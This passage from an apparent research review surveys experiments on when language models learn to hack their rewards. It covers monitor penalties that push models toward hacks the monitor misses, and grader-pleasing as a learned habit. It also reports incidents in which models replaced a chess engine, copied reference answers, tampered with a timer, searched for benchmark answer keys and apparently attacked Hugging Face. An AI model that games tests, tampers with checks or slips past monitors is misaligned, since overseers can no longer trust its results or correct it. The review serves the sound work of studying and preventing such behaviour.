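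Geodesic's example uses the same two positive rewards, but the honest response earns a reward of 0.8 and the hack earns 1. Any delay in learning the higher-reward response therefore protects the honest solution, though the same delay is a nuisance when the reward is right.

How long the protection lasts depends on how similar the two responses are. With features of length 1, Shang and colleagues' formula multiplies the push on the honest attempt by a similarity score between −1 and 1, then adds the result to the push on the hack. At the original starting point, the push is 0.065 on the honest attempt and 0.009 on the hack. If failures resemble neither response, a similarity of 0.5 raises the total push on the hack to 0.041, more than four times what it would get on its own. At −0.5 the total is −0.023, so honest successes make the hack's logit fall. If the features point in opposing directions,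 the policy may never reach the response with the highest reward. The rule that long training ends at the highest reward therefore depends on each action having its own logit.

Shang and colleagues tested some of these ideas by training four language models with 13 reward models each and measuring how well reward model accuracy predicted the language model's improvement. Accuracy was usually a better predictor when the researchers ignored ranking mistakes in which the reward model scored the worse responses below the language model's average. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory captures only part of what makes a reward model useful.

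They also tested partial credit. Each prompt set two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. With partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B earned half a point for each requirement it met. With an all-or-nothing reward, it earned a full point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When it initially met each about equally often, both rewards tended to work. But in some other runs with one much easier requirement, partial credit taught both quickly, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The initial probabilities alone didn't determine how easily a model learned each requirement.

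## Experiments on when language models learn to hack their reward

In the digit experiment, hacking became dominant within 20 rounds, but the model had learned the hack before reinforcement learning began. Under Premise 4, training ends in reward hacking if the reward also reinforces a coarse spurious pattern. To find out when that holds, researchers have planted hacks in training tasks, varied the conditions and recorded how long the hacks took to spread.

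### A bonus for an arbitrary word

The simplest of these experiments appear in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by a company that hosts model training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, for 100 steps. The model wrote short texts and received the reward

$$(1-w)\times\text{task score} + w\times\text{bonus},$$

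where the bonus was 1 if the text contained a particular word and 0 otherwise, and $w$ set how much the bonus counted. The prompt never mentioned the bonus.

In one set of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
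| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no frequency above zero is safe, because training also amplifies rare hacks, though more slowly.

The delay was much shorter than in Geodesic's toy model, where a hack that starts out 25 times rarer takes about 25 times as long to take over. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only four times as long. Up to the halfway point, the odds of using the word rose by about 25% per step for "forgotten" and "midnight", by 13% to 14% for "ocean" and "copper", and by 7% for "Tuesday". The odds probably rose more slowly for the rarest words because the model seldom produced them at first, and a batch without the word can't reinforce it. If each step used 128 stories,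 as the stated batch size suggests, only about one batch in five would have contained "Tuesday" at the start.

The rarest words, "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean", appeared in only one, two and three stories out of 640, so their ranking may be unreliable. The words also differ in how well they suit a forest story. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other words by more than five percentage points, because the model began to write a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else. The model may therefore have been slow to learn to use "Tuesday" partly because the word was hard to fit in, and not only because it was rare.

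### When the task leaves little to learn

In another set of runs, the rewarded word was "silver" and the prompt included precise requirements, such as writing exactly five sentences in lowercase without commas. The researchers kept the prompt and the bonus the same but changed how they scored the task.

| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
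|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | 0.67, rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | 0.72, rising to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model could not do the task, and slowest when it could gradually improve at it. Prime Intellect attributes this to the task reward and the bonus competing for a limited amount of gradient. If every response gets the same task score, only the bonus makes some responses earn more reward than others.

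This competition could arise because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the word, and the bonus adds 0.2 to its reward. If all eight have the same task score, that response's advantage after the division is about 2.6. If the task scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bonus contributes only about 0.6. Without the division, varying task scores would make the updates noisier but wouldn't change the average push towards the word, as long as using the word doesn't affect the task score.

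Adding a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, also failed to prevent the hack, and the model took up the word more readily. The researchers suggest that the rule was so hard to follow that the task score stopped improving, which left the bonus as the main thing to learn.

The post doesn't report how many times the researchers repeated each run with different random seeds, so some of the differences may be chance. The two runs where the model could still improve at the task differed by 19 steps, and the faster of them was only 7 steps behind one of the runs where the task was already solved. The bonus also doesn't have to conflict with the task. In the run that averaged all the checks, the task score rose to 0.95 while the model also learned to add an irrelevant word, which is a weaker failure than the collapse in the digit problem.

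### Why the initial hacking rate is not enough

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, repeated their runs enough to measure how much chance matters. They trained two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) 325 times on programming problems with a loophole. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by supplying its own weak tests instead of solving the problem. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks.

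A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Onset also varied widely between runs of the same model with different learning rates, problem orders or numbers of responses per problem. Sampling more responses per problem could lead to earlier onset, presumably because a rare hack was then more likely to appear. If a model hacks once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 responses contains a hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time.

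This doesn't contradict the forest stories, where the researchers varied the word but kept the model and settings fixed. Frequency can matter when everything else is equal and still predict poorly across different models and settings.

Training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already found. Their explanation fits the fast spread of "silver" when the writing task was too hard for the model.

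To predict when hacking would begin without running the full training, they built a simulator that tracks how often the model solves or hacks each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight training setups for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a setup to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%. Repeated runs vary so much that the gaps of a few steps in the "silver" table are weak evidence of real differences.

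The researchers also used the simulator to select four problem orders that they had designed by hand. These delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. The reward and the set of problems stayed the same, so a training run of a given length could end in hacking under one order and not another. However, the researchers also count correct programs with deliberately weak tests as hacks, so onset doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped solving the problems.

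### Whether hacks transfer between problems

A hack gets more training signal if learning it on one problem makes the model more likely to use it on others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* raises the possibility that a lack of such transfer can prevent hacking. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and gave each type its own faulty verifier. They tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the measure of hacking rose a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty solutions that passed because the tests were incomplete.

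The researchers suspected that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. To check, they fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. Qwen had evidently learned how to find new exploits without becoming much more inclined to use them.

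This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it. The fine-tuning test used a larger Qwen model than the reinforcement learning did. EleutherAI also had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning, so nobody knew whether better transfer would make that model hack sooner.

Qwen 3 models can learn to hack quickly in other conditions. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems that all had the same loophole, which let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every observed run without a countermeasure, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked about 79% of the time on test problems, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests.

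The number of exploit types may explain the contrast. If EleutherAI's problems were evenly divided among the 26 types, each exploit would work on only about 29 problems. Rewards for different exploits would reinforce the same behaviour only if the model learned something the exploits had in common, such as looking for faults in the tests. With a single loophole, the same change in behaviour earns reward on every problem. But the two projects also differed in model sizes, prompts and problems, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

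Deng and colleagues found a clearer sign of transfer in runs where a program only had to pass the examples shown in the prompt. Many responses passed because a wrong program happened to give the right answers for those examples. In far fewer, the model wrote the example answers into the program, yet that behaviour eventually dominated. Writing in the answers works the same way on every problem, while accidental bugs differ from one problem to the next. Problems where the model had taken such shortcuts also ranked high in the simulator's estimates of how hacking on one problem affects the others. These estimates come from a fitted model, so they are weaker evidence than retraining without those problems would be.

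Gradients can also be used to look for a shared signal. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed a gradient for each response, which is the parameter change that would make the model more likely to produce it. They compressed these gradients, sorted them into two clusters, and labelled each cluster by inspecting 16 responses. On code and logic problems, the clusters separated hacks from honest answers with an F1 score of around 80%. (F1 penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100%.) Hacks on different problems therefore tended to push the model in similar directions. But each set of problems had only one kind of loophole, so the result doesn't show that different exploits reinforce one another.

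### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Difficulty also mattered in a logic task that Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). A model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". A verifier that checks only whether the answer labels every train correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound trains. To catch such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since a real rule would still work but a list of the old names would not.

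They gave existing models 250 tasks at each of four levels of difficulty. The table shows results for the two hardest levels.

| Model | Solved, medium and hard | Lists accepted, medium and hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77%, 50% | 3, 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 74%, 44% | 23, 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 50%, 23% | 14, 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 26%, 8% | 0, 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12%, 3% | 147, 184 |
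| OLMo-3.1 32B | 11%, 2% | 3, 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 11%, 2% | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2%, 1% | 0, 0 |

Across all the models, more than 90% of the accepted lists came from the harder half of the tasks, although GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three quarters of the total. Difficulty alone can't explain the lists, because GPT-4o failed almost every hard task but produced no accepted lists. OLMo-3.1 solved no more of these tasks than OLMo-3, but it had been through more reinforcement learning and sometimes produced lists. Helff and colleagues found no accepted lists from models that they believed had not trained on automatically checked rewards, but they had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

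They therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. With the faulty verifier, the reward for correct labels and the reward for real rules rose together until about step 250. The reward for real rules then levelled off while the reward for correct labels kept rising, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the verifier that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run per verifier, but the results show that the same model can learn to list labels or not, depending on which verifier is used in training.

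Here, the model improved at the intended task for 250 steps before the hack spread, which fits poorly with the idea that a model learns the hack first because it is coarse. The timing looks more like Geodesic's example, in which a rare hack takes over after honest solutions have stopped improving.

### Changes before hacking becomes visible

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for changes in a model during such an honest period. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass the tests while failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers.

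The ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the ability to predict the test results at step 47, and the ability to explain an exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, which they defined as hacking in at least 25% of responses at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164. The average score on a complete set of tests rose to 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12.

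In some cases, a combined score for the three abilities predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Among checkpoints where under 5% of responses were hacks, those with high scores averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores averaged 25%. The questions mention that tests may be limited, so the score measures what the model can explain when prompted, which may not be how it reasons while solving a problem.

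Starting from the model at step 180, the researchers then closed two of the three loopholes. The model moved to whichever loophole remained, and after 60 steps, hacks through it made up 49% to 61% of all responses. In another branch, the researchers switched to a correct reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score hardly changed. When they restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

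Beigi and colleagues attribute the quick return to abilities the model had kept. The remaining 3% of hacks may also have contributed, since they gave the faulty reward something to reinforce from the first step. In either case, correcting a reward late in training can hide a hack but leave the model more likely to relearn it than it was to learn it at the start.

Model size also limited hacking. The final hacking rate was 8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version, 48% for a 7-billion-parameter version and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

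### Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects

If designers can't fix the reward, they can use a monitor to flag hacks and penalise them. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on a perfect monitor kept hacking near zero without reducing performance on the programming problems. Discarding flagged responses instead worked slightly less well, and hacking rose to 0.9%. The researchers suggest that the model kept trying to replace the tests in responses whose programs were correct, which the monitor didn't flag.

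Results with imperfect monitors varied widely between runs. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, hacking under the penalty averaged 15%, because one of the three runs had turned to hacking. In most runs with a monitor, the hacking rate either stayed near zero or jumped to between 40% and 60%.

Harder tasks need a larger penalty to discourage hacking. Suppose that a correct answer or an undetected hack earns 1, and that a penalty of 1 cancels the reward for each detected hack. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 0.1 on average. When the model solves only 5% of its problems and rarely hacks, its average reward is about 0.05, so hacking has a positive advantage. If the model instead solves half its problems, its average reward is about 0.5, and hacking has a negative advantage under the same penalty.

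Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can also lead a model to use hacks that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of hack, with a monitor that detected only one. Before reinforcement learning, 2.0% of responses used the detectable hack and 1.6% used the most common of the others. Without any countermeasure, training increased the detectable hack until most responses used it. With a penalty, the detectable hack disappeared and the monitor found nothing, but the model used another hack about 26% of the time. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

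This resembles gradient starvation, in that a hack that already earns reward weakens the incentive to learn another. If seven responses in a group of eight earn full reward and the other earns nothing, each successful response has an advantage of only 0.125, so a new kind of hack gains little when it appears. If a penalty removes the reward from the usual hack, a new hack that is the only success in its group has an advantage of 0.875, which restores the incentive to learn it.

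Ward and colleagues avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged. They add two sets of parameters to the model and let flagged responses update only one set, which they delete after training. In the arithmetic puzzles, this reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero and raised performance on a version without loopholes by about 16 percentage points over the starting model. The other kinds of hacking never spread because the model kept using the detectable hack during training.

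The method can fail if the deleted parameters also hold useful skills, or if the model hacks so often that it no longer produces correct answers to learn from. The researchers chose tasks where they knew penalties would lead to undetected hacks, and they didn't measure how common such tasks are in practice.

### Frequency, difficulty and transfer together

A low initial frequency gives little protection by itself. The hack in *Steering RL Training* began at a frequency of 0.09% or below and still took over in every observed run without a countermeasure. Deng and colleagues compared different models and training setups and found that frequency is also a poor guide to when hacking will begin.

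The evidence on difficulty is more consistent. The experiments with the bonus word, the easy-first ordering and the lists of trains all suggest that hacks become more common when honest work stops increasing the reward. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of difficulty. The bonus-word experiment also suggests that the risk of hacking is the same for tasks a model has already mastered as for tasks it can't do.

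Transfer is most closely connected to coarseness, because it determines whether reinforcement from many problems adds up, but it is also the least tested. A direct test would use the same model and problems, make every problem hackable, and vary only how many different exploits the model needs to hack them all. If coarseness matters, one exploit that works everywhere should spread sooner than 26 that each work on a few problems, even when the model initially uses them equally often.

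## Reward hacks that are harder to learn than the intended behaviour

Beigi and colleagues found that the largest of their three models ended up hacking about eight times as often as the smallest. If models hacked because hacks are easy to learn, the less capable models should have hacked more, since they can only learn easy patterns. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already seen something similar in agents that were not language models.

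### Larger networks that earned less true reward

Pan and colleagues used four simulations, in which agents drove some of the cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and scored every agent on the true reward as well. They then increased the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

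| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health counts too little | No | No |
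| COVID | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute time, because the stopped cars never finished their trips.

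Pan and colleagues found that smaller networks learned the intended behaviour and larger ones learned the hack, which is the opposite of what we would expect if hacking came from a lack of ability. This doesn't prove that the hack was the more complex pattern, because stopping a car is a simple action and they didn't measure how hard each strategy was to learn.

In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals began to fill up. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. Unlike the true reward, the proxy left out the political cost of imposing restrictions when the public could see little sign of infection. The agent hacked the reward by getting better at optimising the proxy, rather than by taking a shortcut.

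Besides network size, the precision of an agent's actions and the length of its training also mattered. In one traffic task, letting agents control their acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, both rewards rose at first as training went on, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

The sudden changes in the table occur between networks of different sizes, so they don't show when a hack appears within a single training run. Under four of the nine proxies, the true reward did not fall as networks got larger, but under one of those four it fell with longer training. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, larger networks generally flew better and earned more of both rewards, but some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

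### True reward that rises and then falls

A language model trained against a reward model often improves before it gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled pairs of responses with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

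They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 responses. Generating more would lower the true reward while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula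 using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results accurately up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in true reward. If the model's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is real. The true reward therefore keeps rising with the score.

Gao and colleagues instead attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their hypothetical example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model can then write answers far longer than any in that data. The robot that pushed a spoon past the person's mouth failed in the same way. This kind of failure appears late in training even though the pattern behind it is coarse.

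The size of the language model mattered little here. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two rewards was also almost the same. That fits poorly with the results from Pan and colleagues, but the researchers tried only two sizes. Larger reward models did reduce the later losses.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger models did, as the preference for coarse patterns would predict. Greater capability may therefore reduce hacks that rely on simple features while increasing those that are harder to learn than the intended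 behaviour.

### Why the fall begins when the easy gains run out

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the rise and fall geometrically, without assuming that the agent prefers simple patterns. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so each policy is a point in a space with flat boundaries. Each reward function has a direction in this space in which it rises fastest.

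Suppose a robot divides its time equally between idling, cleaning floors and cleaning windows. Its owner values floors at 2, windows at 1 and idling at 0, but the proxy reward swaps the values of floors and windows. If training always follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, the robot first replaces idling with cleaning windows. Once it has no idle time left, it can earn more proxy reward only by cleaning windows instead of floors.

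| Stage | Idling | Floors | Windows | Proxy reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy reward and the owner's true reward are both higher for work than for idling, so both rise until no idle time is left. The angle between the two reward directions is 60°. When this angle is below 90° and training starts away from any boundary, the true reward must rise at first, but it may fall after the policy reaches a boundary.

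If designers know that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, they can stop training before the true reward falls. To do this, they stop when the proxy's rise per unit of change in the policy drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. In the example, this rate falls to half its maximum when the idle time runs out. With $\theta = 60°$, the threshold is about 0.87 of the maximum, so training stops at that point, which gives the owner the best result on this path. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was under 30° would continue training and lose the gain.

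Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. They varied how strongly they optimised the policy, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best possible under the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of tests. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real training. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle might start to fall.

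### Early hacks and late hacks

These results suggest two kinds of reward hack. An early hack is easier to learn than the task, so the model finds it before learning the task, or abandons the task for it almost at once. Copying the hint in the digit problem is an example. A late hack appears after the model has raised its reward by getting better at the task and that improvement has begun to slow, as in the logic task where a model started to list trains after about 250 steps.

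The idea that learners favour the coarsest learnable pattern predicts early hacks. It is also consistent with the order of events in a late hack, since the model learns the easier, honest behaviour first. But it gets the outcome wrong, because if the first pattern kept out the others (Premise 3), a model that had learned to do the task honestly would go on doing so.

Reinforcement learning can move a model from the intended behaviour to a hack whenever the hack earns more reward, which is why hacking eventually replaces the intended behaviour in Geodesic's toy model. Similarly, in supervised learning, networks switched from relying on a digit's shape to relying on memorised watermarks when they had enough data.

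Early and late hacks also need different remedies. Stopping training sooner can preserve the gains made before a late hack. It does little against an early hack, because there is no good earlier model to return to, so designers have to fix the reward or change the model's initial tendencies.

A hack that appears late in training isn't necessarily hard to learn, though. The rewarded word "Tuesday" spread slowly through the forest stories because the model rarely used it, and writing at excessive length takes no special skill. The coarse-pattern explanation has the most trouble with hacks that appear late and that a weaker model can't learn.

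### Hacks that take several steps

Many such cases come from recent language models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects some early ones, nearly all from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning. When researchers at Palisade told models to beat a powerful chess program, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the program with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position.

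The same post quotes an assessment of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of its attempts at two sets of tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program copied the answer from the reference program, which had just done the same calculation. o3 described this in a comment as a "cheating route", and later tampered with the timer.

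According to the post, many of these hacks would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. Its author also has the impression that many of them follow failed attempts to do the task honestly, which would make them late hacks within a single task. The author lists how often this happens as an open question.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. In a test of web research, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims. Rogero interprets this as an apparent attempt to cheat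 on their assigned tests.

These hacks require planning and a good understanding of computer systems, but more capable models don't always hack more. In the three reports Rogero compares, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found generally more hacking in more capable models, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less. A stronger model can carry out more hacks but can also solve more tasks without them, so the result may depend on how hard the tasks are. One benchmark in the survey found that models with no hacks on standard tasks could start hacking on harder versions.

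A hack by a finished model is also weak evidence about the order in which the model learned things. Breaking into a server takes many skills, and the model may have learned all of them by doing tasks as intended. Reinforcement learning may have added only a tendency to look for whatever checks the answer, which the model could have learned early from much simpler hacks.

Versions saved during training are more informative. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the o3 experiments, describes a late version asked for an odd number. A stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, an early and a late version both wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. But the early version had already been through some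 reinforcement learning, so even this comparison can't show when the habit began.

### Whether pleasing the grader is itself a coarse pattern

Defenders of the coarse-pattern explanation reply that each hack may be complicated, but "work out what the grader rewards and do it" is a single strategy. It earns reward on every task, while a trick that exploits one fault earns reward only on tasks with that fault.

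Ajeya Cotra made a related argument in 2022 about what she called "playing the training game". People who judge a model's work across many tasks will sometimes reward the wrong thing. Training will then favour a model that understands its training and aims for reward, because that model will score higher than one that is always honest and helpful.

Doing what the user intends is just as general, however, so generality alone can't explain why a model would learn to please the grader instead. The difference has to come from the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader rewards the intended answer on 95% of tasks and only a wrong answer on the rest. A model that always gives the intended answer earns an average reward of 0.95. A model that tries to please the grader earns 0.99 if it predicts the grader's preference correctly 99% of the time, but only 0.90 if it does so 90% of the time. Trying to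 please the grader therefore earns more reward only if the model mispredicts the grader less often than the grader makes mistakes, which in this example means on fewer than 5% of tasks.

Critics of Cotra's argument have used this kind of threshold to object to it. They argue that gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so the model should be bad at manipulating its graders before it is good at it. If designers score clumsy manipulation below honest work, for example by sometimes using much more careful graders, training should push the model back towards honest work before it becomes skilled at manipulation.

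That objection assumes that a model improves at manipulation by practising it. A model could instead learn about people, software and its own training from honest tasks, and exploit its graders only once it was likely to succeed. Beigi and colleagues' results fit this possibility, because their model could explain how to exploit the tests about 60 steps before it began to hack them consistently. But a model that waits for a good opportunity must already be aiming for reward, and the origin of that aim still needs to be explained.

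Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, and the model need not want reward or even have a concept of it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests so that the test program skips them. It could do this out of habit, without thinking about how it earns reward. On this view, a model may not learn to aim for reward even if doing so would score highest, so researchers have to check whether it does.

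### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Changing only those beliefs is difficult. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on invented documents about a European law that favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style. The main experiments therefore always use two authorities that disagree.

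The measure is the difference between the two copies of the model, which learned opposite preferences,

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code has style $f$, $G_f$ means that the grader wants the style, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority doesn't. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

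Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3's gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. The averages use log-odds so that styles the model almost always or almost never used still count. On two of the four main evaluations, though, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

The contrast was largest in the test where a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing tasks by any means, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, where the model had a reason to falsify reports, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

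Training on one narrow hack may have a similar effect. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On a set of short programming tasks, the average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than the trick. However, Redwood compared them with the original models, not with models that had the same amount of training under a sound reward, so some of the increase could come from reinforcement learning in general.

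These measurements are the best evidence that pleasing the grader can become a shared pattern, but they fit less well with the idea that it is the coarsest. A pattern with the strongest signal from the start should appear early, but this one was still growing late in the run. EleutherAI's experiments suggest the same. Their 26 kinds of exploit should have favoured a general habit of looking for faults in the tests, but the Qwen 3 models learned to hack slowly, if at all.

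One answer is that the pattern behind such a hack becomes coarse only once a model knows enough about graders. This is reasonable, since which patterns are available depends on the learner, but it explains nothing if researchers say it only after seeing a model hack. They would need to measure the model's knowledge of its grader first and use it to predict the hacking. Such measurements look possible. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable training environments differently, and that this difference grows during training. Interfering with the model's representation of the grader lowered its training reward.

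The o3 evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents or recalling them while reasoning, and found that neither explained the increase.

If models learn to please their graders, more varied training tasks may not help the way they did in CoinRun. A model that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward on every new task, so training does not penalise it.
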